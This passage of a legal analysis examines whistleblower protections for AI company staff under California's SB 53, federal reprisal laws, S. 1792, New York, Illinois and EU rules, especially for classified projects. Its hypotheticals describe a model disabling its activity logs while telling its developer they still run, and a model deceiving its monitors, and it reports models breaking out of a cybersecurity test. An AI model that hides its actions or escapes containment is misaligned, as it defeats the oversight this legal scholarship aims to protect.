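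The Act protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient: the attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Employees may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The context points to California's, since the Act also requires the attorney general to send the state legislature an annual report on these disclosures. No provision protects an employee who goes to the press, though the signatories of the 2024 letter had wanted that protection as a last resort.

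### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting either subject anonymously. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, but an officer or director whom the employee has accused does not receive that material.

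The regular reports to directors are the strongest feature, because they stop middle managers from suppressing a complaint indefinitely. The anonymity is weaker because, as LawAI notes, the company could often work out who wrote a report, especially if only a small group may use the channel, and the Act does not bar it from trying. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

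On a classified project, using the company's reporting channel could be dangerous for the employee. Classified information does not belong in a web form on the company's ordinary network, and directors usually have no need to know it. An employee can safely report that the company skipped a test its published framework requires, for example, only if that fact and everything else in the report are unclassified.

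### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee can sue in state court. She must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. Federal law sets the same burdens of proof in suits by employees of ordinary defense contractors.

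A fired engineer can also ask for an early injunction, and the court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. In deciding whether temporary relief is just, the court must consider whether refusing it would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in effect during an appeal, so the company can't delay her relief by appealing.

Lawyers disagree about what money employees can recover for retaliation. The section mentions attorney's fees but not back pay or other damages, and Luskin expects that omission to cause litigation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, written for employers, states that employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. The Act's remedies add to those under other state laws, and Luskin notes that California courts already allow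 suits over firings that violate public policy. The Act's penalties of up to $1 million cover failures under the transparency rules, not retaliation.

### The older law for all employees

SB 53 expressly leaves in place Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. According to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), the section protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation and employees whose employer suspects them of planning a report.

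| | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Covered employees of frontier developers | Employees in any industry |
| Subjects | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violation of the Act's transparency rules | Violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule |
| Outside recipients | Attorney general; "a federal authority" | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body that is conducting an inquiry |
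| Exception for trade secrets | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for retaliation | None in the section | Up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee |
| Clause that yields to federal contracts | Yes | No |

An employee who is not "covered" can therefore still report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules under section 1102.5, but not a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5's trade-secret exception could matter at AI companies, which may regard test results and training methods as trade secrets. SB 53 has no such exception.

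For classified work, the older law, section 1102.5, sometimes protects employees better than SB 53. Suppose a developer falsifies security records on an Army project, in breach of federal rules. An employee in any job could report this to the Defense Department's inspector general. Because the inspector general is a government agency, section 1102.5 would forbid the company to punish her for the report, and she would not need to show that 50 people were in danger.

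### A model on a Secret network

SB 53 is harder to apply to a danger that may break no law. Suppose a developer in San Francisco supplies a modified version of its general-purpose model to a military command, which runs it on a Secret network to find and fix weaknesses in the command's own systems. An engineer on the developer's safety staff who monitors the model discovers that it has been switching off its activity logs while sending the developer messages that they are still running. The model can reach systems whose failure could kill hundreds of people, and her managers decline to act.

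She has a good claim to be a covered employee, because monitoring for this kind of deception is her job. The danger also fits the definition, because the model is evading its developer's control. The Labor Code sections refer to a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A modified general-purpose model probably still qualifies, but a system built only to label aerial photographs would not, even if a frontier developer built it.

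If officers ordered the model to attack an enemy's network and supervised the attack, SB 53 would not treat it as a cyberattack without human oversight, no matter how much damage it risked.

Where she works also matters. LawAI reads the Labor Code as governing only people whose employment falls under California law, so an engineer in the same company's Virginia office might have no claim. Courts also generally hold that when a state has given up jurisdiction over a federal base, state employment laws passed after the transfer do not apply there. SB 53 passed in 2025, so it might not protect an engineer who works every day on such a base in California.

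### "Lawful activity of the federal government"

Section 1107's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin objects that lawful federal activity can still be deadly, citing the government's legal atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which harmed people's health for decades.

How far the exclusion covers contractors is debatable. The company in the example would argue that the military command is lawfully operating the model on its own network, so the exclusion covers any resulting risk. It could add that the definition already requires the developer's own work to contribute materially to the harm, so the exclusion would have little purpose unless it covered some cases where the government uses a model supplied by a developer. The May 2026 agreements, which allow classified deployment for "lawful operational use",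 would help the company.

The engineer would answer that the risk comes from a model evading control, which no official approved. The two neighboring exclusions, for information publicly available elsewhere and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute, both cover harms that can't fairly be blamed on the model. Read the same way, the federal exclusion covers only harms that result from the government's own choices. The Act also directs courts to interpret it liberally.

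Her reading seems better on these facts. The exclusion makes most sense for risks that the government knowingly takes, such as casualties from a strike that a model helped to plan, and less sense for a defect that defeats the government's purpose. But the company's argument would become much stronger if the command learned of the problem and lawfully decided to keep the model running, which is when an engineer might most want to report.

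An employee will find it hard to judge whether a classified program is lawful, because the legal opinion behind it may itself be classified. The reasonable-cause standard should help, since an engineer who reasonably but wrongly believes an operation is unlawful has a fair argument that she is still protected.

The exclusion does not mention violations of the transparency rules. If the developer's published framework promises certain tests for every frontier model and the company skips them for the military version, the engineer can report the breach without having to argue about whose activity created the risk. The company may also have made a materially false statement if it publishes a reassuring risk summary that its classified tests contradict. The Act lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it doesn't let them make misleading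 claims in the remaining text.

### A federal authority and a state attorney general

Her protection also depends on whom she tells. The Act doesn't define "a federal authority", but an inspector general fits the ordinary meaning, as a federal official with legal power to investigate. LawAI also thinks the term is broad on its face. The agency's program manager, who already has a need to know, should qualify as well.

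Whether the term covers Congress is less certain. LawAI and Luskin doubt that it includes individual members. The liberal-construction clause supports including a committee that oversees the program, but "authority" more naturally describes an office that can act on a report. Section 1102.5 is clearer when the complaint involves illegality, since it protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A congressional committee that had opened an inquiry should qualify.

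The two sets of law work together best when a whistleblower reports to an inspector general. Federal law can make the classified disclosure lawful, as the December 2024 changes do for disclosures to inspectors general of intelligence elements, and SB 53 can then forbid the company to punish the whistleblower for it. LawAI's criticism of SB 53, that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, is less serious here because an inspector general has jurisdiction over the agency that runs the model.

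SB 53 protects the engineer's report to the California attorney general, but a state office is not authorized by default to receive federal classified information. Even a state official with a federal clearance would lack the need to know unless the federal government had granted it.

The drafters expected some reports to touch on national security. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may forward employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, and must "strongly consider" national security when they do. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. These precautions apply after a report has reached the state, so they can't make the original disclosure lawful. The Act also requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit certain developers' reports to staff with a "specific need to know", but this rule applies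 only to that office's staff and has no effect on federal access.

### When a federal contract or federal law prevails

Under section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The Act does not define a strict conflict.

Classified contracts usually require the company to keep classified information from unauthorized people. Read literally, SB 53 forbids company rules that stop a covered employee from giving the attorney general relevant information, even if it is classified. The company can't obey both requirements, so the contract's secrecy requirement overrides SB 53. It would probably also override SB 53 if the company fired someone for making that disclosure. An employee who revealed classified details to the state could therefore lose her claim under SB 53 and face prosecution.

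The same contract normally creates no such conflict if she goes to an inspector general, because a duty to keep secrets from unauthorized people doesn't require a company to fire someone for telling an authorized one. The exception also applies only "to the extent" of the conflict, so one incompatible clause should not remove the whole project from SB 53.

An agency and a developer could write a conflict into their contract. They might agree that all safety concerns must go through the agency's contracting officer, and the company could then argue that an employee's direct report to an inspector general broke the agreement. The employee may never have seen the contract. Section 4701 of title 10, a federal law, limits such terms on ordinary defense projects by barring agreements that waive employees' rights, but it excludes intelligence work.

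The Defense Department has used "other transaction" agreements to buy AI prototypes. A company with such an agreement might argue that the agreement is not a contract to escape section 4701, but it would have to argue that the agreement is a contract to benefit from section 5(d). The two statutes have different purposes, so these positions aren't strictly contradictory, but an employee's lawyer would certainly point out the tension between them.

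Section 5(d) covers only contracts between the government and the developer. It doesn't cover Standard Form 312, the employee's own agreement with the government, but SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts doesn't apply to that form anyway.

Under Section 5(e), the Act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This would be true without the clause because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress has considered bills that would displace state AI laws such as SB 53, but preemption questions can also arise for a classified project under existing federal law.

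A company would probably cite *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that state law could not make a military contractor liable for a design whose reasonably precise specifications the government had approved. The company would argue that state courts should not interfere with classified procurement either. But the decision protects choices the government made, and the government does not normally direct a contractor to fire a safety engineer.

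The employee has a closer precedent in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained about radioactive contamination and lost her job. A federal law already protected nuclear whistleblowers, and General Electric argued that it barred her state-law claim for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Section 4701 expressly preserves an employee's other rights and remedies, which makes it difficult to argue that Congress meant federal law to be the only protection for defense contractors' employees.

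The question is harder for intelligence contracts. If SB 53 applies to them, it could give workers a right to sue, which section 3234 of title 50, the federal ban on reprisal in intelligence contracting, does not provide. The government could respond that Congress deliberately withheld that right to keep intelligence disputes out of court. In *English*, the Court refused to infer from the limits of a federal remedy that Congress had barred state claims, but that case did not involve classified programs, and judges usually defer more to the government when secrets are involved.

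### Would the engineer win?

Suppose the engineer reports her findings through a secure system to the Defense Department's inspector general, a federal authority that can lawfully receive them, and the company fires her. She lives and works in San Francisco, her job is to monitor the model, and the danger she reported is that the model evades control. On these facts, none of SB 53's limits clearly bars her claim, and the burden of proof shifts to the company once she shows a connection between the report and the firing.

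The company's best response would be that she was a deployment engineer outside the covered group, that the prospect of 50 deaths was speculative, that any risk came from a lawful military operation, and that a state judge can't assess the danger without examining a classified system. If the government asserts the state secrets privilege, both sides may be unable to prove important facts, and the court might dismiss the case. However, a dispute over her manager's emails and the date of the firing might not require the secret material.

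The company would be in a stronger position if the agency withdrew her clearance before the company acted against her. SB 53 binds frontier developers and can't restrain a federal agency, so the company could argue that it had a legitimate, independent reason to remove her because she could no longer enter the workplace. She could ask the state court to order the company to keep her on unclassified work, but the court could not order the agency to restore her access.

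If she had sent the same classified logs to the California attorney general, her claim would probably fail under section 5(d) or because of preemption. Her claim would be much stronger if she had sent that office an unclassified report, for example that the company had broken its published framework. She would still need to be sure that the facts were unclassified, both individually and in combination.

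### The courts so far

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower provisions, for classified projects or any others. *Kim v. X.AI Corp.*, a lawsuit in the state court for Santa Clara County, may test related questions. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders that its chatbot, Grok, posed discrimination and public safety risks, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* lists SpaceX as a second defendant. Kim's allegations concern warnings inside the company about a commercial product, so even a ruling in his favor would not address the federal exclusion or section 5(d).

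The attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of covered employees' reports each year, beginning on January 1, 2027. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise national security, so a report about a classified project might not be recognizable in it.

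## What do other AI whistleblower laws and bills add?

Outside California, general employment law protects an AI company's staff better than most AI statutes do. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section, and the European rules exclude purely military systems and classified information. The most ambitious proposal in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), would let employees on intelligence contracts sue over retaliation, which existing federal law seldom allows. But it would protect only disclosures that are already lawful, and the bill will lapse if it isn't passed before this Congress ends in January 2027.

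| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Recipients outside the company | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Labor Law § 740 | Current and former employees, some independent contractors | Government agencies, courts, Congress | Creates no channel |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Government and law enforcement agencies | Creates no channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as the AI Act applies it | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Public authorities; the public in some cases | Yields to secrecy law; the AI Act excludes purely military and national security systems |
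| S. 1792 (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member or committee of Congress | Covers only "lawful" acts; has no exclusion for intelligence work |
| S. 5601 (bill) | Nobody; it puts a duty on companies | Defense Department, which informs the armed services committees | Covers large defense suppliers |

### New York and Illinois

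New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An early draft also barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported a risk. Legislators removed that ban before passing the bill in June 2025, and the final text does not restore it.

Employees in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. It protects employees who report a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes federal agencies and members of Congress. They don't need to work in safety or show that 50 lives are at risk. A report about the AI system that could overload a power grid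 fits easily under section 740, though it fits awkwardly into SB 53's three categories.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that otherwise protect mainly reports of illegality. Illinois is also an exception. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered reports to a government agency about a substantial and specific danger, if the employee believes in good faith that the danger exists. An engineer there can rely on that act even if SB 315, the frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in July 2026, has no whistleblower rules of its own, though its final text is worth checking for them.

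The RAISE Act still helps employees indirectly. Once it is in force, a developer that hides a reportable incident breaks state law, and section 740 protects an employee who reports the violation.

Neither state's general law makes it lawful to disclose classified information. An inspector general counts as a government agency under both, so either law can protect an employee who uses a lawful federal channel. However, Section 740 usually requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, before she goes to a public body. On a classified project, her supervisor may have no need to know. The law waives this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Otherwise she would have to find a supervisor with access to the program, or describe the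 problem without revealing anything classified.

### The European rules

Article 87 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through their work.

The EU whistleblower directive protects an employee who reports a breach of the EU AI Act, or a reasonable suspicion of one, but not one who reports a danger alone. However, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a developer that ignores a serious danger may be breaking that duty. The employee can use the company's internal channel or go straight to a public authority. Unlike SB 53 and S. 1792, the directive also protects her if she goes public after the authorities have failed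 to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

The AI Act and the directive both leave gaps for classified work. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that a company supplies or uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The directive leaves EU and national laws on classified information in force, and it generally excludes breaches of procurement rules that involve defense or security. It ordinarily protects whistleblowers from liability for breaking a confidentiality duty, but not when the material is classified.

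The AI Act excludes AI systems only when they are used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model across Europe and supplies a modified version to a US military command. A researcher in its Paris office finds, in unclassified tests of the commercial model, that it deceives the people monitoring it, and the company has never assessed that risk. She can report this to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models. She can't add that the same thing happened on the command's Secret network, because the AI Office isn't authorized to receive US classified information. Her colleague in San Francisco would ordinarily not be protected by the EU Whistleblower Directive, which works through the employment and secrecy laws of EU member states.

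### What S. 1792 would let employees report

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and four other senators from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to support the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it. Grassley's main argument was that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements frighten employees into silence.

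The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply to employers generally, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Its definition of AI is very broad, although it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. Unlike SB 53, the bill would therefore cover a data-analysis firm that connects someone else's model to an Army database. It would protect independent contractors as well as employees. The bill already named contractors when Grassley introduced it, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them.

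Employees could report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that "could potentially" let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that outsiders could copy a model's weights would not have to show that anyone had tried or that a theft would cause harm.

Under the bill, an "AI violation" can be a breach of any federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no equivalent of SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity, and it doesn't specify whose failure counts, so an agency that knowingly kept a dangerous model running would seem to commit an AI violation.

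This provision of S. 1792 protects reporting a failure to respond to a danger, though supporters usually describe it as protection for reporting the danger itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the breakout and warned the government. Under S. 1792, her protection would depend on what the company already knew. If she had warned her managers and they had dismissed the warning, she could report that failure. If she went to a federal agency first, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond to anything.

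A court could read the clause more broadly, since an employer that never noticed an obvious danger has arguably failed to respond to it. The bill also protects people who reasonably believe a violation has occurred, even if they are wrong. Still, Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York does.

The clause does fit the complaints AI employees have made. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times found that month that OpenAI staff had warned of poorly supervised model tests, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If that account is accurate, those employees could have reported a failure to respond.

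### Recipients and the word "lawful"

The bill protects reports to the attorney general, "the appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it protects reports to a supervisor or anyone the employee reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem.

Inspectors general are missing from that list. The Defense Department's inspector general has a criminal investigative service and could count as a law enforcement agency. The IC IG is harder to count as one because it is still asking Congress for authority to employ criminal investigators. If an employee took a classified complaint to an inspector general, the safest channel, her former employer could argue that she had told the wrong official.

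The bill also does not mention classified information. It protects "any lawful act" of providing information, which leaves secrecy law unchanged. If an engineer described a classified test to her own senator, the disclosure would probably be unlawful and therefore unprotected, even though the bill lists every member of Congress as a recipient. Her disclosure would be lawful if she followed the ICWPA procedure to reach an intelligence committee, which is also a listed recipient.

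House members launched the bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. An employee could lawfully bring it unclassified concerns. But the caucus is an informal group, and joining it does not give a member a need to know about a classified program.

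### Remedies under S. 1792

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the employer to federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation that includes legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force her into arbitration first.

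These remedies would matter most on intelligence contracts, where section 3234 of title 50 forbids reprisal but gives employees no right to sue. S. 1792 has no intelligence exclusion. The engineer whose company moved her to a chatbot team after she reported a flaw in a bomb-mapping model could bring her case before a jury if she could show a failure to respond and if the inspector general counted as a proper recipient. The government would probably object that section 3234 already sets out the scheme for intelligence contractors, and the bill does not specify how the two would interact.

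The bill requires an employee to complain to the Labor Department before suing. It borrows its procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, section 42121 of title 49, which requires the complaint within 90 days of the reprisal. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as offering a six-year period, but that limit applies to lawsuits. Someone who waited a year after being fired before complaining could therefore have lost her claim.

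The department would also have to tell the employer what the complaint alleges and outline the evidence. Its investigators would not normally have a need to know about a classified program, so the employee would have to base her complaint on facts such as the dates of her report and her dismissal. Those facts may be enough to show retaliation, but are less likely to be if the company argues that her warning was unreasonable and she needs the test results to respond.

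The bill would also do little to protect against the loss of a security clearance. It restrains an "employer", defined as a "person" who pays for work. The federal government grants and revokes clearances, and under the Supreme Court's decision in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government.

### Grassley's attempt to pass the bill

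In late September 2026 Grassley asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast-track procedure that any one senator can block. The attempt failed. The Legal 500's November 5 article did not name an objector, and the bill was still pending then. According to Lau and colleagues, Republican senators blocked two attempts to fast-track AI safety bills that month.

One of the blocked bills, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a "kill switch" in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul objected because an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. A similar complaint about the breadth of S. 1792's definition of AI would be weaker, because that bill would not require changes to any product and would only forbid companies to punish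 people who report problems.

The bill expires when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical language in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass. In late November, lawmakers were still circulating possible additions to that bill, mostly on chip exports. If the amendment fails, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

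### How the FRONTIER Act could displace state laws

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace much of state law on the most powerful AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), that draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft also had its own whistleblower protections.

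*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Trahan's office told Saxena that the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

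A ban on retaliation is none of those three things, so SB 53's whistleblower sections would probably survive. But if section 9(b) displaced SB 53's transparency rules, those sections would cover much less, because there would be no transparency rules left to breach. A covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger, but she could no longer make the easier complaint that her company had skipped a test it had promised to run.

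Other laws would fill part of the gap. California's older section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 both protect reports that a company has broken federal law, which would include the new federal duties. S. 1792 would also protect these reports if Congress passed it. The employees who would lose the most are those who now use SB 53 because section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets.

Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. Her November 19 version would not override state laws that are more protective, so SB 53's transparency rules could continue wherever they require more than the federal ones. Politico reported that she may advance this version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

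Meanwhile, states face pressure from the White House. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have given whistleblowers at the largest AI developers a right to sue. It cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the administration told the senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

### S. 5601: a duty on Pentagon suppliers

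On September 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601), which would instead make the company report. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies with, or seeking, at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a developer that did.

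These companies would report their security policies to the department and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report espionage, theft or sabotage affecting their models, and report any incident or development that presents an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The secretary of defense would then have seven days to inform the Senate and House armed services committees. The bill was in the Senate Armed Services Committee when The Vanguard USA described it, and it too lapses in January.

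The Vanguard USA's account includes no rights for employees, but the duty to notify the department could still help them. If an engineer on a military project tells her managers about an acute risk and they fail to notify the department, the company has broken a rule tied to its contract, and Section 4701 would protect her if she reported the violation to an inspector general. The 72-hour notice would also inform the armed services committees of the danger, which employees cannot do through the ICWPA procedure.

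The bill also poses a risk to whistleblowers. It would make companies account for how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or sabotage. An engineer who gathers logs to document a dangerous model can look much like one preparing to steal it. Unless the bill's wording separates lawful reporting from theft, a company that wants to satisfy the Pentagon would have a reason to suspect both.

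### Joining AI law to the classified channels

None of these bills creates a route for classified reports about AI. Congress could build one from existing laws, and the smallest change would be to name inspectors general in S. 1792 as recipients of reports. Inspectors general already receive classified information, so this would not give anyone new access to it.

A larger change would let employees on any classified AI project, including one for an ordinary military command, report serious dangers to the congressional committees that oversee the work. The Energy Department's 1999 program, which names the committee members and cleared staff who may receive classified disclosures, offers a model.

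The usual objection to letting more people receive classified complaints is that it would lead to more leaks. This objection is strongest against proposals like the one in the 2024 open letter by AI company employees, which asked for a route to an independent expert body. Such a body would need clearances, secure premises and a need to know, which the executive branch would have to grant. The objection is weaker for the armed services committees, whose cleared staff already handle secret weapons programs. Employees with no lawful way to be heard also have more reason to go to a reporter. The executive branch would probably also renew the constitutional objection it made in the 1990s to any route that bypassed agency heads. The ICWPA avoids that objection by sending complaints through agency heads, but complaints have stalled at that step.

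A second objection is that inspectors general employ mostly auditors, lawyers and investigators, few of whom are likely to know whether a model's odd behavior in a test means anything. They have only 14 days to judge an intelligence complaint, so a cautious official might reject a sound warning about a model's deception because it seems like science fiction, or forward a weak one because nobody in the office could question it.

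The problem looks manageable because inspectors general already hire or borrow specialists to review satellites and weapons, and "appears credible" doesn't require them to reproduce a test. Finding specialists with no stake in the answer is harder. An agency's own AI staff may have approved the model, and the developer's engineers work for the company that the complaint may accuse. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, is one possible source, though its access to those models depends largely on the companies' cooperation. A small cleared team that served all the inspectors general would be more independent, but Congress would have to pay for it. The IC IG recently asked Congress for investigators' powers and a system to track complaints, but not for such a team.

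## Can an employee report a practice that is dangerous but lawful?

An employee can usually report a dangerous practice even if it is lawful. Each law sets its own test for how dangerous the practice must be, so a report can qualify under one law but not another. Such reports matter for AI because few rules limit how much risk a developer or agency may accept. If officials know that a model might kill people and lawfully decide to use it anyway, an employee who objects has no violation to report and must rely on the parts of these laws that cover danger.

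| Law or bill | What she may report | Belief required | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent-concern procedure | A "serious or flagrant" problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security | None stated; the inspector general decides whether the complaint qualifies | None |
| Federal reprisal laws for contractors' staff (sections 3234, 3341(j), 4701 and 4712) | A "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | None |
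| SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause to believe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| S. 1792 (bill) | A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security | Reasonable belief | None |

### Two official descriptions of an urgent concern

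The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes two different descriptions of an urgent concern. ODNI's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* includes anything an employee reasonably believes to be evidence of lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* lists the statute's three kinds of urgent concern, none of which is danger to the public.

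The code supports the narrower description. Section 416, in the copy PolicyRisk updated in September 2026, has no public-danger category, and neither does the amended definition that DeVine quotes for all three statutes. ODNI's broad list closely follows the Whistleblower Protection Act, which excludes the staff of intelligence agencies. However, the narrower page still limits serious or flagrant problems to activities "involving classified information", a condition Congress has dropped.

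A dangerous but lawful fault can be an urgent concern, because a "serious or flagrant problem" need not be a violation. But the fault has to lie in an intelligence activity. If an engineer relies on the broad page and reports some other danger, her complaint may never start the deadlines for reaching Congress. Section 3234, which forbids reprisal against intelligence contractors' staff, does cover reports of public danger. The broad page is therefore a better guide to which reports are protected from reprisal than to which will reach the intelligence committees.

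### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

Much of the guidance on this phrase comes from the case of Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the US Park Police. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a House subcommittee staffer that a shortage of money and officers was putting the public at risk. Her agency removed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board treated her warnings as a policy disagreement, which it thought the law protected only if no reasonable person could defend the policy.

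The Federal Circuit, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), held that the board had used the wrong test. The board had taken it from cases about gross mismanagement, and Congress had listed public danger separately. The appeals court gave three factors for judging a danger:

1. How likely is the harm? The law does not protect a report of a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
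2. When would the harm occur? Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
3. How grave would the consequences be?

The court linked likelihood and timing to whether a danger is specific, and gravity to whether it is substantial. It also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. The law does not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains generally that the agency is not doing enough for the environment, but it does protect a nuclear regulator's engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate.

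When the case returned two years later, the Federal Circuit found in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that the law protected Chambers's statement about rising accidents on an understaffed parkway. The court observed that employees who won earlier cases had described either actual harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. One, a designer of body armor for soldiers, had warned that real mines greatly exceeded the threat he was told to design for. Another had objected to handing safety management for nuclear weapons transport to people without the right training.

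In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board then considered each of Chambers's other statements. Together, the two decisions show which statements the law protects.

| What Chambers said | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers instead of the recommended four | Yes | The harm had happened, and she identified the cause |
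| Drug dealers were taking over smaller parks after patrols moved to the monuments | Yes | The harm had happened |
| Officers had ignored drunk drivers because an arrest would take two officers off the street | Yes | The danger already existed |
| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with limited bathroom breaks | No | She gave no example of a serious consequence |
| The staffing crisis would "almost surely result in the loss of life" or of a monument | No | She gave no facts by which anyone could judge the prediction |

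The board ordered the agency to cancel her removal, six and a half years after it took effect.

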